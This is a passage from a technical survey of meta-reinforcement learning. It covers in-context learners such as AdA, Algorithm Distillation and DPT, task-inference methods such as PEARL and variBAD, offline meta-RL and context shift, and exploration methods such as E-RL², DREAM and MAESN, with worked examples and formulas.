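Agents trained on trials of up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13 episodes. Agents trained on trials of up to 24 episodes, with a memory four times as long, kept improving over trials of more than half an hour. Lengthening the memory without lengthening the training trials did not help, because the agents had never learned to use the extra memory.

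### The comparison with human players

Bauer and colleagues wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and trained human players. Median scores for both rose with the number of episodes, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks, particularly in the early episodes. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also compared AdA and the players each with their own best results. AdA failed on a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object to push another, which is extremely rare in XLand. People failed on some tasks that AdA could solve, probably because the controls were demanding.

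The result supports the claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale in this world, but it doesn't show that AdA learns as efficiently as a person overall. At 7.5 decisions per second, its 100 billion training steps amount to over 400 years of play, all in the world where it was tested.

### Imitating a learner: Algorithm Distillation

A transformer can also acquire a learning algorithm without doing any RL itself. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, start with an ordinary RL algorithm, the source, and run it from scratch on many separate tasks. They save everything it does, from its first random moves to its final policy. A transformer then trains to predict each action from the history before it:

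L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | history of run n up to step t)

The source gets better over each history, so a model that predicts the source's actions accurately also has to predict the improvement. On a new task, the model starts with an empty context, acts, adds the results to the context and predicts what the source would do next.

The order of the data is essential. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same model on expert trajectories alone, it failed to learn within the trial in most environments, because nothing in those trajectories showed how to improve from bad play to good play. The context also has to span more than one episode. In one of their grid worlds, the model needed two to four episodes of context to become nearly optimal.

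They tested the method in dark rooms, where the agent knows its own coordinates but has to find an invisible goal, and in a 3D water maze with a hidden platform. The model learned from 2,000 saved histories for each dark-room environment and 4,000 for the maze. It matched RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in the maze. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that collecting the histories can require thousands of RL training runs, and that a transformer's ability to learn in context can fade as its own training continues.

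Algorithm Distillation can learn faster than its source algorithm. If the training data include only every tenth episode of each history, consecutive episodes in the context show the improvement the source made over ten episodes. Laskin and colleagues found that a model trained this way needed much less data on a new task than the source, but its final performance was no better and generally slightly worse. The model learns by imitation, and the data contain no example of a policy better than the source's last one.

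### Does the imitator use its prior?

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfectly trained model does. Given the history x, it chooses action a with probability

π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) · P_source(a | x, M)

They conclude that Algorithm Distillation performs posterior sampling, because the formula weighs each task M by its probability given the history. But these weights affect the model's predictions only when the context x lacks something that influenced the source, such as older episodes or the experience of other copies of the agent training in parallel. If x contains everything the source has observed, P_source(a | x, M) is the same for every M, because the source has no access to the task either. The weights add up to 1, so the formula reduces to the source's own action probabilities, and the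 model copies the source without using the task distribution.

This would explain a result from Laskin and colleagues. They trained models on bandits with ten arms, where the rewards were usually on the odd-numbered arms, and tested them on bandits where the rewards were usually on the even-numbered ones. RL² failed, while a model trained to imitate bandit methods from the UCB1 family did nearly as well as the methods themselves. Those methods have no preference for odd-numbered arms, so the model didn't learn one. But this also means the model can't exploit such a pattern when it does hold, whereas an agent trained on the return would learn to try the odd arms first.

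### Predicting the optimal action: the Decision-Pretrained Transformer

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) train their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) on a different kind of label. Each training example consists of a set of transitions D from some task, a state s, and the label a*, which is the action an optimal policy for that task would take in s. The model minimises −log π_θ(a* | s, D). The transitions can come from random play, since the model isn't trained to imitate them.

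Ortega and colleagues' argument about imitating experts who know the task applies here too, so sampling actions from the model amounts to posterior sampling. For example, if D shows that door 1 is empty, the model opens each of the other doors a third of the time.

Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for a model that fits the training data perfectly, provided the actions in D depend only on what the data collector had observed, without inside knowledge of the task. In tasks with several steps per episode, the model must also see the actions it has already taken in the current episode. Otherwise it could act on different guesses about the task from one step to the next. The version they tested doesn't see these actions, so it only approximates posterior sampling in such tasks.

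DPT can do better than the algorithm that collected its data. In one experiment, each bandit arm's average reward depended on a few hidden numbers shared by all the arms, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The data came from a Thompson sampler that treated the arms as unrelated. DPT learned to use the connection between arms and did almost as well as a specialised algorithm that received the arms' features in advance. This was possible because DPT's training labels were the optimal arms, not the Thompson sampler's choices.

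In a 10 × 10 dark room with new goals, DPT used random data with an average return of 1.1 to produce a policy with a return of 61.5. A model trained by Algorithm Distillation gained less from the same data because it was trained to improve on what it saw by one stage rather than go directly to the best policy.

The main drawback of DPT is that it needs optimal actions during training. Lee and colleagues relaxed this requirement by taking the labels from agents trained with ordinary RL, with little loss in performance. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) makes the choice of labels explicit in a framework where one algorithm collects the context and a second, the "expert", supplies the actions to predict. The method is DPT when the expert knows the best action, and its loss becomes that of Algorithm Distillation when the same algorithm is used for both.

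The sign beside the four doors shows what models can learn from each training signal. The rewards below are averages over four episodes for perfectly trained models.

| Training signal | Data needed | Reads the sign? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return over the whole trial | Interaction with the training tasks | Yes | 3 |
| Actions of a source that searches door by door | Its complete learning histories | No | 2.5 |
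| Actions of a source that reads the sign | Its complete learning histories | Yes | 3 |
| Optimal action in each task | Any transitions, plus the right door | No | 2.5 |

Supervised training is easier and more stable than RL, but it doesn't reward an agent for gathering information that will be useful later. It can also produce agents that adapt more slowly. Grigsby and colleagues used RL to train AMAGO to maximise its return over the first 500 steps of a task where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Their replication of Algorithm Distillation, which uses supervised training, took several thousand steps longer to reach its final level of performance.

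### Compressing the history

Attention takes a lot of computation in long trials, so many researchers have recently tried to keep its recall without storing every step. Ma and colleagues' Recurrent Algorithm Distillation stores recent transitions in full in a buffer. When the buffer fills up, a second transformer compresses its contents and the previous summary into a new summary, which has a fixed number of vectors.

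Ma and colleagues tested the compressed model on a bandit task with an interruption. The agent pulls arms 50 times, takes a series of meaningless steps without reward, and then pulls arms 50 more times. A standard model with a short window lost the information from the first half and had to explore again. The compressed model retained it, and still matched its source algorithm when the interruption was four times as long as in training. Compared with standard Algorithm Distillation, it reduced computation per action by 93% on robot-arm tasks. The reduction was 58% on the task with the key and the door, where rewards are rare and it is harder to tell what to keep. Compression also brings back a weakness of recurrent networks, because training has to pass gradients through a chain of summaries. Ma and colleagues name unstable training as a key limitation.

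*METTA*, from October 2026, divides the history by episode. Its fast weights W form a small network f that learns to output the value v of each step when it receives the key k:

W ← W − η ∇_W ½‖f_W(k) − v‖²

Feeding a query into f retrieves an approximate value, much as attention would, but from a store of fixed size. At the end of each episode, the agent keeps one summary vector, and in later episodes it uses attention over these summaries. For E episodes of T steps, full attention requires computation proportional to E²T², while METTA's design requires computation proportional to E²T. With ten episodes of 500 steps, that is 25 million compared with 50,000, ignoring constant factors.

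METTA's constant overhead makes it slower than TrMRL, a transformer that attends to individual steps, in short trials, but it is faster with long contexts. METTA takes about 2.2 milliseconds per step whatever the length of the history, while TrMRL takes 1.1 milliseconds with a context of 100 steps and 9.2 with 500. At 500 steps, both use about 5 megabytes of memory.

In a 7 × 7 maze where only the goal gives a reward, METTA visited 45% of the open cells, compared with 33% for TrMRL, and repeated its earlier routes less often. Switching off the updates to W greatly reduced its success, so the agent was using its fast memory. METTA also succeeded in more than half of its attempts on families of robot-arm tasks absent from training. The paper cites this as evidence that learning at test time helps with unfamiliar families, but switching off the updates made little difference on the ten-family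 version of the same benchmark, which weakens that claim. The agent can see the goal there and mainly has to recognise the type of task. Carrying summaries from one episode to the next did help.

State-space models are another way to keep the computation per step from growing with the length of the history. In their simplest form, they update a memory h by a linear rule, h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t, where x_t is the latest input. Like any recurrent network, they do a fixed amount of computation per step when the agent acts. But because the rule is linear, the effects of many inputs can be calculated in parallel during training, which an ordinary recurrent network doesn't allow. Ma and colleagues mention a 2023 application to in-context RL. In METTA's experiments, replacing the fast-weight memory with Mamba, a recent state-space model, gave similar results on the ten-family training tasks but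 clearly worse ones on new families.

### Language models that try again

Language models are transformers too, and their context can hold earlier attempts at a problem. Ordinary RL for language-model agents usually rewards each attempt separately, so it doesn't reward the model for using one attempt to prepare for the next.

LaMer, a method from 2025, trains a language-model agent on several attempts at the same task, such as a puzzle or an online shopping request. After each attempt, the model writes a reflection that stays in its context for the next attempt. The outer loop counts rewards across attempts, so the objective is the same as in RL², with text as the memory.

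Meta reinforcement fine-tuning, also from 2025, applies the idea within a single answer. It divides a model's reasoning about a mathematics problem into blocks and treats each block as an episode. The model receives a reward for a correct final answer and a bonus for each block that makes a correct answer more likely.

| | LaMer | Meta reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One puzzle or request | One mathematics problem |
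| Episode | One attempt | One block of reasoning |
| Inner loop | Reading past attempts and reflections | Reading the reasoning so far |
| Outer loop | RL on rewards across attempts | RL on the answer and on progress towards it |

The comparison with a hidden task fits LaMer better than it fits mathematics problems. A failed move in a puzzle can reveal something about the environment that the agent couldn't have known. A mathematics problem is fully visible from the start, and the model gets no new observations as it reasons. It is uncertain only because it hasn't done the calculation yet, so Bayes' rule over possible tasks doesn't describe what it learns between blocks.

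Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show behaviour that once required specially designed training, and that without precise measures it is hard to tell how much of this behaviour is genuine meta-learning. Repeated attempts alone can look like learning. Three independent guesses, like MAML's three episodes with a fixed policy, find the right one of four doors 58% of the time. A model that remembers its failures finds it 75% of the time, so only a success rate above 58% would be evidence that the model had learned from its earlier attempts.

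## Inferring a hidden description of the task: PEARL and variBAD

RL² and most transformer agents train their memory only to raise the return, without otherwise specifying what it should contain. Task-inference methods instead compress the context (the transitions the agent has collected so far in the current task) into a short vector z that represents the task. The policy π(a | s, z) then chooses actions from the current state and z. The vector z is a latent variable, which means the agent never observes it and has to infer it.

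The inner loop is an encoder, a network that turns the context into an estimate of z. The weights of the encoder and the policy are meta-parameters and stay fixed in a new task, while z changes. Beck and colleagues describe task inference as an attempt to turn a meta-RL problem into the easier multi-task problem, in which the agent knows which task it faces. The estimate z therefore only has to capture the differences between tasks that change the best policy. For a robot that must run at an unknown speed, z could be a single number.

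The two best-known methods are PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL) and variBAD (variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL). Both represent the agent's uncertainty about z as a Gaussian distribution, but they train the encoder differently and give the policy different information about z.

### One Gaussian per transition

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced PEARL. Its encoder takes a single transition c_n = (s, a, r, s′) and outputs a mean μ_n and a variance σ_n² for each entry of z. Multiplying these Gaussians together gives the belief over z:

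q(z | c) ∝ N(z; μ₁, σ₁²) · N(z; μ₂, σ₂²) · … · N(z; μ_N, σ_N²)

A product of Gaussians is itself Gaussian once rescaled. Its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is the sum of the separate precisions, and its mean is an average weighted by precision:

1/σ² = Σ_n 1/σ_n²

μ = σ² · Σ_n μ_n/σ_n²

Suppose one transition gives a mean of 1 with variance 1, and another gives a mean of 3 with variance 0.5. Their precisions are 1 and 2, so the product has a precision of 3 and a variance of 0.33. Its mean is (1 · 1 + 2 · 3)/3 = 2.33, which is closer to the more precise estimate.

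PEARL's encoder takes a product over the transitions, so their order makes no difference. This matches Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each task by the probability of each observed transition in that task. Finding door 1 empty and then door 3 empty leaves the same belief as finding them in the opposite order. A recurrent network would have to learn from data that order doesn't matter. PEARL's encoder can also process all the transitions in parallel. However, this argument holds only if the agent sees the full state. Otherwise, the meaning of a transition can depend on those before it, and shuffling them loses information.

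The four doors show how the encoder and policy can work together. Let z have four entries, and let the policy open the door with the largest one. Before any data, each entry has mean 0 and variance 1, so each door has a 1/4 chance of being opened. If door 1 is empty, the encoder could output a mean of −10 and a tiny variance for the first entry, and leave the others at mean 0 and variance 1. With a new draw of z, the policy then never opens door 1 and opens each of the others a third of the time. After a second empty door, the product of the encoder's outputs rules out both doors and leaves an even chance between the last two.

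Unlike Bayes' rule, the product always makes the Gaussian narrower with each new transition, because every factor adds precision. This happens even when a transition should leave the agent less sure. For example, two contradictory estimates with means of −3 and 3 and variances of 1 combine into a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, so the agent becomes more confident in a value that neither estimate supports. Training can arrange z so that this rarely matters, as in the doors example, but it isn't guaranteed to.

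In a new task, the agent uses posterior sampling with a learned belief. It draws z from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and keeps that value for a whole episode. It then adds the episode's transitions to the context, updates the belief and draws a new z.

### Training on stored data

PEARL can reuse old data because it trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. SAC learns a critic Q(s, a, z) and makes actions more probable the more highly the critic rates them. It also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. The policy and critic treat z as if it were part of the state. Leaving out the discount factor, the critic loss is

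L_critic = E[ ( Q(s, a, z) − (r + V̄(s′, z)) )² ], with z drawn from q(z | c)

where V̄ is a slowly updated estimate of the value of the next state. A stored transition remains a valid example for this loss even if the policy has changed since, whereas MAML and RL² need fresh episodes.

The critic loss also trains the encoder. Writing z as μ + σε, where ε is random noise, lets the gradient pass through the random draw to μ and σ. Rakelly and colleagues found that this worked better than training the encoder to raise the policy's return or to reconstruct states and rewards. They add a penalty for moving the belief away from the prior:

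L_KL = β · KL( q(z | c) ‖ N(0, 1) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For one entry of z with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is 0 for the prior, 0.5 when the mean and variance are both 1, and about 2.94 for the product in the example above. Information about the task raises the penalty, so it stays in z only if it lowers the critic loss by more. This discourages the encoder from memorising irrelevant details of the training tasks. The penalty also keeps z in the region that the prior covers, which matters because the agent draws z from the prior before it has any data.

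```
start with random weights for the encoder q, policy π and critic Q
repeat:
    for each training task:
        c = nothing
        several times:
            draw z from q(z | c), or from the prior if c is empty
            act with π(a | s, z) and store the transitions
            c = a sample of the task's transitions
    for many training steps, in a batch of tasks:
        c = recent transitions;  b = transitions from the whole store
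        draw z from q(z | c)
        improve Q and q on the critic loss for b, plus the KL penalty
        improve π on b, using Q
```

PEARL draws the context c from its most recent batch of data, which it replaces every 1,000 training steps, and draws b from all the data it has stored. It restricts c to recent data because, in a new task, the agent infers z from data that its current policy has just collected. If the encoder were trained on transitions from a much earlier policy, its inputs at test time would differ from those it was trained on. On the half-cheetah speed problem, performance fell significantly when Rakelly and colleagues drew c from all the stored data too.

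This result is compatible with the rule that the agent's policy drops out of the belief update, which Humplik and colleagues rely on in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* to train their own belief network on stored data. The rule concerns an exact belief, whereas a neural network is reliable only on inputs similar to its training data, and the policy determines which inputs occur.

### PEARL's experiments

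Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six families of simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Episodes lasted 200 steps.

| Family | What varies | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, direction | Forwards or backwards | 2 | The same 2 |
| Half-cheetah, speed | Target speed | 100 | 30 |
| Ant, direction | Forwards or backwards | 2 | The same 2 |
| Ant, goal | Position of the goal | 100 | 30 |
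| Humanoid, direction | Direction on a plane | 100 | 30 |
| Walker | Physical parameters | 40 | 10 |

The researchers compared PEARL with MAML, ProMP and a version of RL² trained with PPO, and scored each agent after it had collected two episodes in the new task. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples, and its final performance was 50–100% better in five of the six task families. The other methods ran for 100 million steps. The results are averages over only three training runs.

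The comparison changes two things at once, because PEARL both infers z and learns off-policy, whereas the other three methods learn on-policy. The researchers tried to train a recurrent agent off-policy, but couldn't get reasonable results. PEARL's special encoder seems to contribute little to the final score. When they replaced it with a recurrent network and kept everything else the same, performance on the half-cheetah speed problem was similar, though training was slower. When they also trained the actor and critic on whole trajectories rather than unconnected transitions, performance dropped steeply. Much of PEARL's advantage therefore seems to come from separating inference of z from policy learning, which lets the policy train on well-mixed old data.

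The random draw of z matters most when rewards are rare. In another test, a point robot had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only within a fixed distance of the goal (0.2 in the harder version). PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes on average. It also reached a higher final return than MAESN, an earlier method that adapts a latent variable by gradient steps, and trained on about 1 million steps compared with MAESN's 100 million. A version of PEARL that used a single estimate of z instead of a distribution failed. It explored only by randomizing each action separately, which rarely produces sustained movement toward one part of the semicircle.

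During meta-training, both PEARL and MAESN received a dense reward that reflected how close they were to the goal. The test therefore shows that PEARL can use a learned family of goals to search efficiently, but not that it can learn the family from rare rewards. Hoppmann and Scholz note that researchers still often use PEARL as a benchmark.

### Predicting the rest of the trial: variBAD

In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf and colleagues train the encoder to predict what the environment will do. The encoder is a recurrent network that outputs a mean and a variance for z after every step. A second network, the decoder, uses z to predict the next state and reward for any state and action. The decoder is shared across tasks, so z has to encode the differences between them.

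Ideally, training would maximise the log-probability of the states and rewards τ in the whole trial, given the agent's actions. That requires an average over every possible z, which is too expensive to compute. The usual solution is to maximise a lower bound on it:

log p(τ) = log E_{z∼q}[ p(τ | z) · p(z)/q(z) ] ≥ E_{z∼q}[ log p(τ | z) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The first term rewards accurate predictions and the second penalises a belief that departs from the prior. VariBAD applies the bound at every step t, using the belief from the previous step as the prior:

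ELBO_t = E_{z∼q(z | τ up to t)}[ log p(whole trial | z) ] − KL( q(z | τ up to t) ‖ q(z | τ up to t−1) )

The encoder receives only the past, but the decoder has to predict both the past and the future of the trial. This is possible because training happens after the trial has finished. If the decoder predicted only the past, z could store just what had happened. Because it must also predict the future, the encoder has to infer what past events imply about parts of the task the agent hasn't visited.

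After door 1 turns out to be empty, for example, the decoder has to predict whether door 2 has the reward. Each sampled z could mean "door 2", "door 3" or "door 4", which would let the decoder predict with certainty. But it would be wrong 4/9 of the time, and the log-probability penalty for confident errors has no limit. A better solution is a z for which the decoder gives door 2 a probability of 1/3. The mean of z, as well as its variance, can therefore carry information about the agent's uncertainty.

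The full objective adds the return and the ELBO terms, with a weight λ for the latter:

J(return over the trial) + λ · Σ_t ELBO_t

In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues train the encoder and decoder only on the ELBO and train the policy separately with on-policy RL. This avoids conflicts between the two objectives and speeds up training. The encoder and decoder can train on a large store of old trajectories, but the policy must train on recent ones. The agent doesn't use the decoder in a new task. Without the decoder and its loss, variBAD would reduce to RL².

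### Acting on a sample and acting on the belief

VariBAD's policy receives the mean and variance of z, while PEARL's receives a single sample. Suppose two beliefs about z both have a mean of 0.4, but the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. Both can produce a sample of 0.4, and PEARL's policy would then act identically, although the agent knows much more about the task in the second case. VariBAD's policy can learn to gather information under the first belief and exploit what it knows under the second. Humplik and colleagues found that acting on samples did worse in their early experiments, and instead gave their policy the activations of a hidden layer in the belief network.

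Sampling from the belief has the practical advantage of making an agent explore without the policy having to learn how. A policy that acts on the whole belief has to learn through RL that some actions lead to higher reward later because of the information they reveal.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested variBAD in a grid of 5 × 5 cells with one hidden goal. The agent had four episodes of 15 steps, gaining 1 for each step on the goal and losing 0.1 for each step on any other cell. The Bayes-optimal policy searches the possible cells in an efficient order, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level from the third episode, while posterior sampling needed six. What the agent had inferred could be seen in the decoder's predicted chance of reward, which fell to zero for cells it had visited without finding the goal, and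 in the variance of z, which dropped close to zero once it found the goal.

RL² also came very close to the Bayes-optimal return, but variBAD found the exact Bayes-optimal solution in 4 of 20 training runs and RL² in none. The difference was clearer when the researchers ran both agents for six episodes, two more than in training. RL²'s performance dropped after the fourth episode, probably because its memory became unstable, while variBAD's belief had stopped changing.

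On four MuJoCo problems, only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. PEARL did well from the third episode, and E-MAML and ProMP needed many more. When the half-cheetah had to run left, variBAD and RL² corrected their direction within the first episode, but PEARL sometimes ran right for the first two. A single episode reveals the direction, so exact posterior sampling could make this mistake only once. PEARL's delay is therefore partly due to its implementation.

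The ranking depends on which resource the designer wants to save. PEARL used far fewer training samples than variBAD, and its training on the half-cheetah direction problem took about 24 hours, compared with 48 for variBAD and 60 for RL². ProMP and E-MAML took 5 to 8 hours. These times are rough estimates from shared machines. On the walker problem, variBAD's performance declined late in training, so the researchers reported results for the agent from halfway through training. They also found that predicting only rewards worked best on all four problems, even the walker problem, where the tasks differ in their dynamics.

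### Choosing what the encoder learns from

PEARL trains z on the value of actions, and variBAD trains it on predictions. Both use information that RL already produces. If the designer knows more about the training tasks, the encoder can also learn from that knowledge.

The most direct signal is a known label, such as the position of the goal. In simulated training, the designer usually chose the task and can supply this label. Humplik and colleagues train a belief network to predict such labels from the agent's history. Each training example pairs a history with the task that produced it, so a network that minimises the prediction error learns the correct probabilities, by the same argument as for the network that predicts coin tosses. The label can also be the task's index or the action an expert would take. The agent doesn't need labels in a new task. In their experiments, this supervision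 made learning faster and improved final performance, and the agents discovered Bayes-optimal search strategies.

However, a label can contain too little or too much information. Numbering the tasks doesn't show that tasks 16 and 17 are nearly the same, and a full description of a kitchen may include irrelevant details such as its oxygen level. Beck and colleagues describe a method called IMPORT that addresses this by training an informed policy, which has access to the label c, at the same time as the meta-RL agent. A network g compresses the label into the information useful to the informed policy, and the encoder ĝ learns to infer the compressed label from the agent's data D by minimising (g(c) − ĝ(D))².

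Contrastive losses don't need a description of the tasks, but the designer has to know which trajectories come from the same one. FOCAL, a method for training on fixed datasets, uses

L = ‖z_i − z_j‖² if i and j are the same task, and 1/(‖z_i − z_j‖² + ε) if they are different

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The loss pulls together vectors from the same task and pushes the others apart.

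| Signal for z | What the designer has to know | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of actions (PEARL) | Which transitions share a task | Depends on a critic that is still learning |
| Prediction of rewards and states (variBAD) | Nothing beyond the trials themselves | May store details that don't affect the best action |
| Contrastive loss (FOCAL) | Which trajectories share a task | Any difference between datasets can separate the tasks |
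| Known label | A description or index of each task | The label may be uninformative or contain irrelevant facts |

Sources disagree about whether PEARL uses privileged information. Beck and colleagues list it among methods that use no information about the task, while Humplik and colleagues say it relies on the identity of the training task. Both are right in a sense, because PEARL's encoder never receives a task label, but the algorithm stores each task's transitions separately and so needs transitions to be grouped by task.

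Recent work combines these signals or changes what the model predicts. Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, argue that contrastive losses distinguish tasks without identifying their dynamics, and that reconstruction can miss dependencies over long horizons. They train the encoder to predict compressed states several steps ahead. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, also predict compressed states, because full states become harder to predict as they grow. In a test with a simulated humanoid under varying wind and gravity, adding the inferred context reduced the average error in joint positions from 132.7 to 121.5. An agent trained and tested without these variations had an error of 117.2, so the inferred context removed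 most of the error that the variations had added.

### Learning from fixed datasets

PEARL reuses old data but continues to collect new data. In offline meta-RL, the agent trains only on a fixed dataset for each task, which suits fields such as healthcare where trial and error is expensive or unsafe. In most formulations, a different policy, called the behaviour policy, collected the data for each task, and it can mislead the encoder.

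Suppose that in each of the four door tasks, the data came from an expert who knew which door held the reward. The dataset for task 1 contains only successful openings of door 1, the dataset for task 2 only those of door 2, and so on. The encoder can then identify every training task from the action alone, without using the reward. In a new task, the agent might open door 2 and find it empty. The encoder would still output the z for "the reward is behind door 2", because in training that action always meant task 2, and the agent would keep opening door 2.

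Researchers call this problem context shift. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, describe it with a formula from an earlier method, UNICORN. Let X_b be the states and actions in the context, which depend on the behaviour policy, and let X_t be the rewards and next states, which the task determines once the states and actions are given. The information that z contains about the context splits into two parts:

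I(z; X) = I(z; X_t | X_b) + I(z; X_b)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first part is the information z carries about how the task responds to actions, and the second is the information it carries about which actions were chosen. In the expert's door data, a z that identifies the door carries 2 bits about the choice of actions and none about the responses, since the reward is always 1. If the doors were opened at random instead, z would carry 0.81 bits about the response to a single opening.

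A method called CSRO therefore penalises information about states and actions in z, but some of that information can be necessary. After the agent opens one door and finds it empty, it should believe that the other three remain possible. This belief reveals which door the agent opened, so removing all information about actions would destroy the belief too. The conflict disappears only when the context is long enough to identify the task.

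Qian and colleagues' own method, MetaSTAR, trains a transformer to predict the next compressed state from past states, rewards and actions, and adds FOCAL's contrastive loss. They tested agents both with stored context from the new task and with context the agents collected themselves. The table shows average returns on the ant direction problem and on navigation with sparse rewards.

| Method | Ant, stored context | Ant, own context | Navigation, stored context | Navigation, own context |
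|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 194 | 115 | 28 | 5 |
| CSRO | 141 | 109 | 13 | 4 |
| UNICORN | 210 | 140 | 40 | 6 |
| MetaSTAR | 236 | 230 | 42 | 21 |

The gap between the two kinds of context shows how much the choice of test matters. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026) gives the agent a small dataset from the new task before it acts. If a similar behaviour policy collected that dataset, a z that encodes that policy would still work, and the problem would not show up in the score.

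MetaSTAR almost eliminates the gap on the ant problem, but its return on sparse navigation still halves. UNICORN did slightly better than MetaSTAR with its own context on two other problems, half-cheetah speed and the one-legged hopper. The averages come from three training runs. Better losses can't recover information that the data lack. No encoder could learn what an empty door means from the expert's door data, which contain no empty doors. Qian and colleagues built their datasets from the full training histories of separate agents, which include early mistakes as well as skilled behaviour.

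Even a z that describes the task correctly may be of no use if the policy has never trained on anything similar. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument about tasks outside the training range, such as a higher speed than any in the data. Their method, PLATO, takes the z of a training task and pushes it away from the average z of the batch, with a larger push for values already near the edge. An ensemble of learned models then imagines short trajectories for the new z. The more the models disagree about a step, the less that step counts in training the policy:

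weight = 1/(1 + λ · disagreement)

PLATO trains the critic only on real transitions, because errors in imagined ones could accumulate in the critic's estimates. It had the highest average return outside the training range on all eight MuJoCo problems, though the advantage was small on several. On the humanoid direction problem, an offline version of PEARL scored 687 outside the range, while four newer methods designed mainly to improve z scored 457 to 624. PLATO scored 806, which supports Jeong and colleagues' view that the policy needs attention as well as the encoder. On the ant direction problem, which remained hard, PLATO's return fell from 617 inside the training range to 139 outside it.

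## Training an agent to explore a new task

An encoder can infer a task only from what the agent has seen, so the agent also has to learn to gather informative experience. RL² and variBAD train on the return from the whole trial. The policy that maximises this return is called Bayes-optimal, and it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. In practice, training often settles on a policy that hardly explores.

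### Why training gets stuck

The example of the sign beside the four doors shows how this happens. In a trial of two episodes, an agent that reads the sign and then opens the right door earns 1, while the best door-by-door search earns 0.75 on average. But an untrained network doesn't connect a 3 on the sign with door 3. If it opens the named door with probability q after reading the sign, it earns q on average, and q starts at 1/4. Opening a random door in both episodes earns 0.5 on average, so RL makes reading less likely.

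Meanwhile, the agent gets better at searching the doors, which raises the return that reading the sign has to beat from 0.5 to 0.75. Reading can't beat that until the agent has practised following the sign, and by now it seldom reads it. If it reads the sign in 1% of trials and then guesses right a quarter of the time, it earns a reward for following the sign in only one trial in 400.

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem and analyses a bandit much like the doors, in which one action reveals the task and the others reveal nothing. RL² estimates the revealing action's value from the reward that follows, which stays low until the agent can use the information. The paper's method, DREAM, learns the value of that action separately. In this simple setting, DREAM provably needs fewer samples than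 RL² by a factor that grows at least as fast as A^T · N, where A is the number of actions, T the number of steps in an episode and N the number of tasks.

*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes task-exploration from meta-exploration. Task-exploration is the exploring a trained agent does in a new task, such as reading the sign. Meta-exploration is the search, during training, for a good way to explore. An agent that never reads the sign in a new task may have had too little meta-exploration to discover that reading it increases its reward. Rewards lost during meta-exploration don't matter, since only the final policy counts.

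### Ignoring early rewards: E-RL²

One remedy is to stop charging the agent for exploring. Stadie and colleagues, who introduced E-MAML, made a similar change to RL². Their E-RL² divides each trial into exploration and exploitation episodes, and computes the return for the policy gradient as

R_t = Σ_{j ≥ t} γ^j · r_j · χ_j

where χ_j is 0 in exploration episodes and 1 in exploitation episodes. The network still receives the real rewards as inputs, so it can use them to identify the task.

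In the two-episode trial, reading the sign no longer means giving up reward. An untrained agent averages 0.25 in the second episode whether it has read the sign or opened a door. Once it learns to use the result of opening a door, its average after doing so rises to 0.5, so reading the sign is better when q exceeds 0.5 instead of 0.75. The problem is easier, but an agent that can't yet follow the sign still has no incentive to read it.

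On the changing grids of Krazy World, ordinary RL² agents kept finding a single goal square and then stopped exploring. E-RL² overtook E-MAML after about 14 million training steps and had the best final score, though its results varied most early in training. The method assumes that the agent will have free exploration episodes when deployed. Beck and colleagues note that a free period encourages risk-taking, which wastes training resources when it fails. E-RL² also discards early rewards that might have helped the agent learn basic skills.

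### Structured noise: MAESN

Many tasks give the agent no sign of where the goal is, so it has to search by trial and error. Randomising each action separately rarely moves a robot far. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* (Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues, 2018) introduced MAESN, which randomises the plan for a whole episode instead. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a vector z from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the policy π(a | s, z) receives the same z at every step. One draw might send the robot north and another east.

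PEARL explores in a similar way but infers z with an encoder, while MAESN adjusts the distribution of z with policy-gradient steps:

μ′ = μ + α_μ ∇_μ J(θ, μ, σ)

σ′ = σ + α_σ ∇_σ J(θ, μ, σ)

Each training task i has its own initial μ_i and σ_i. The outer loop trains these and the shared weights θ to maximise

Σ_i [ J_i(θ, μ′_i, σ′_i) − KL( N(μ_i, σ_i) ‖ N(0, 1) ) ]

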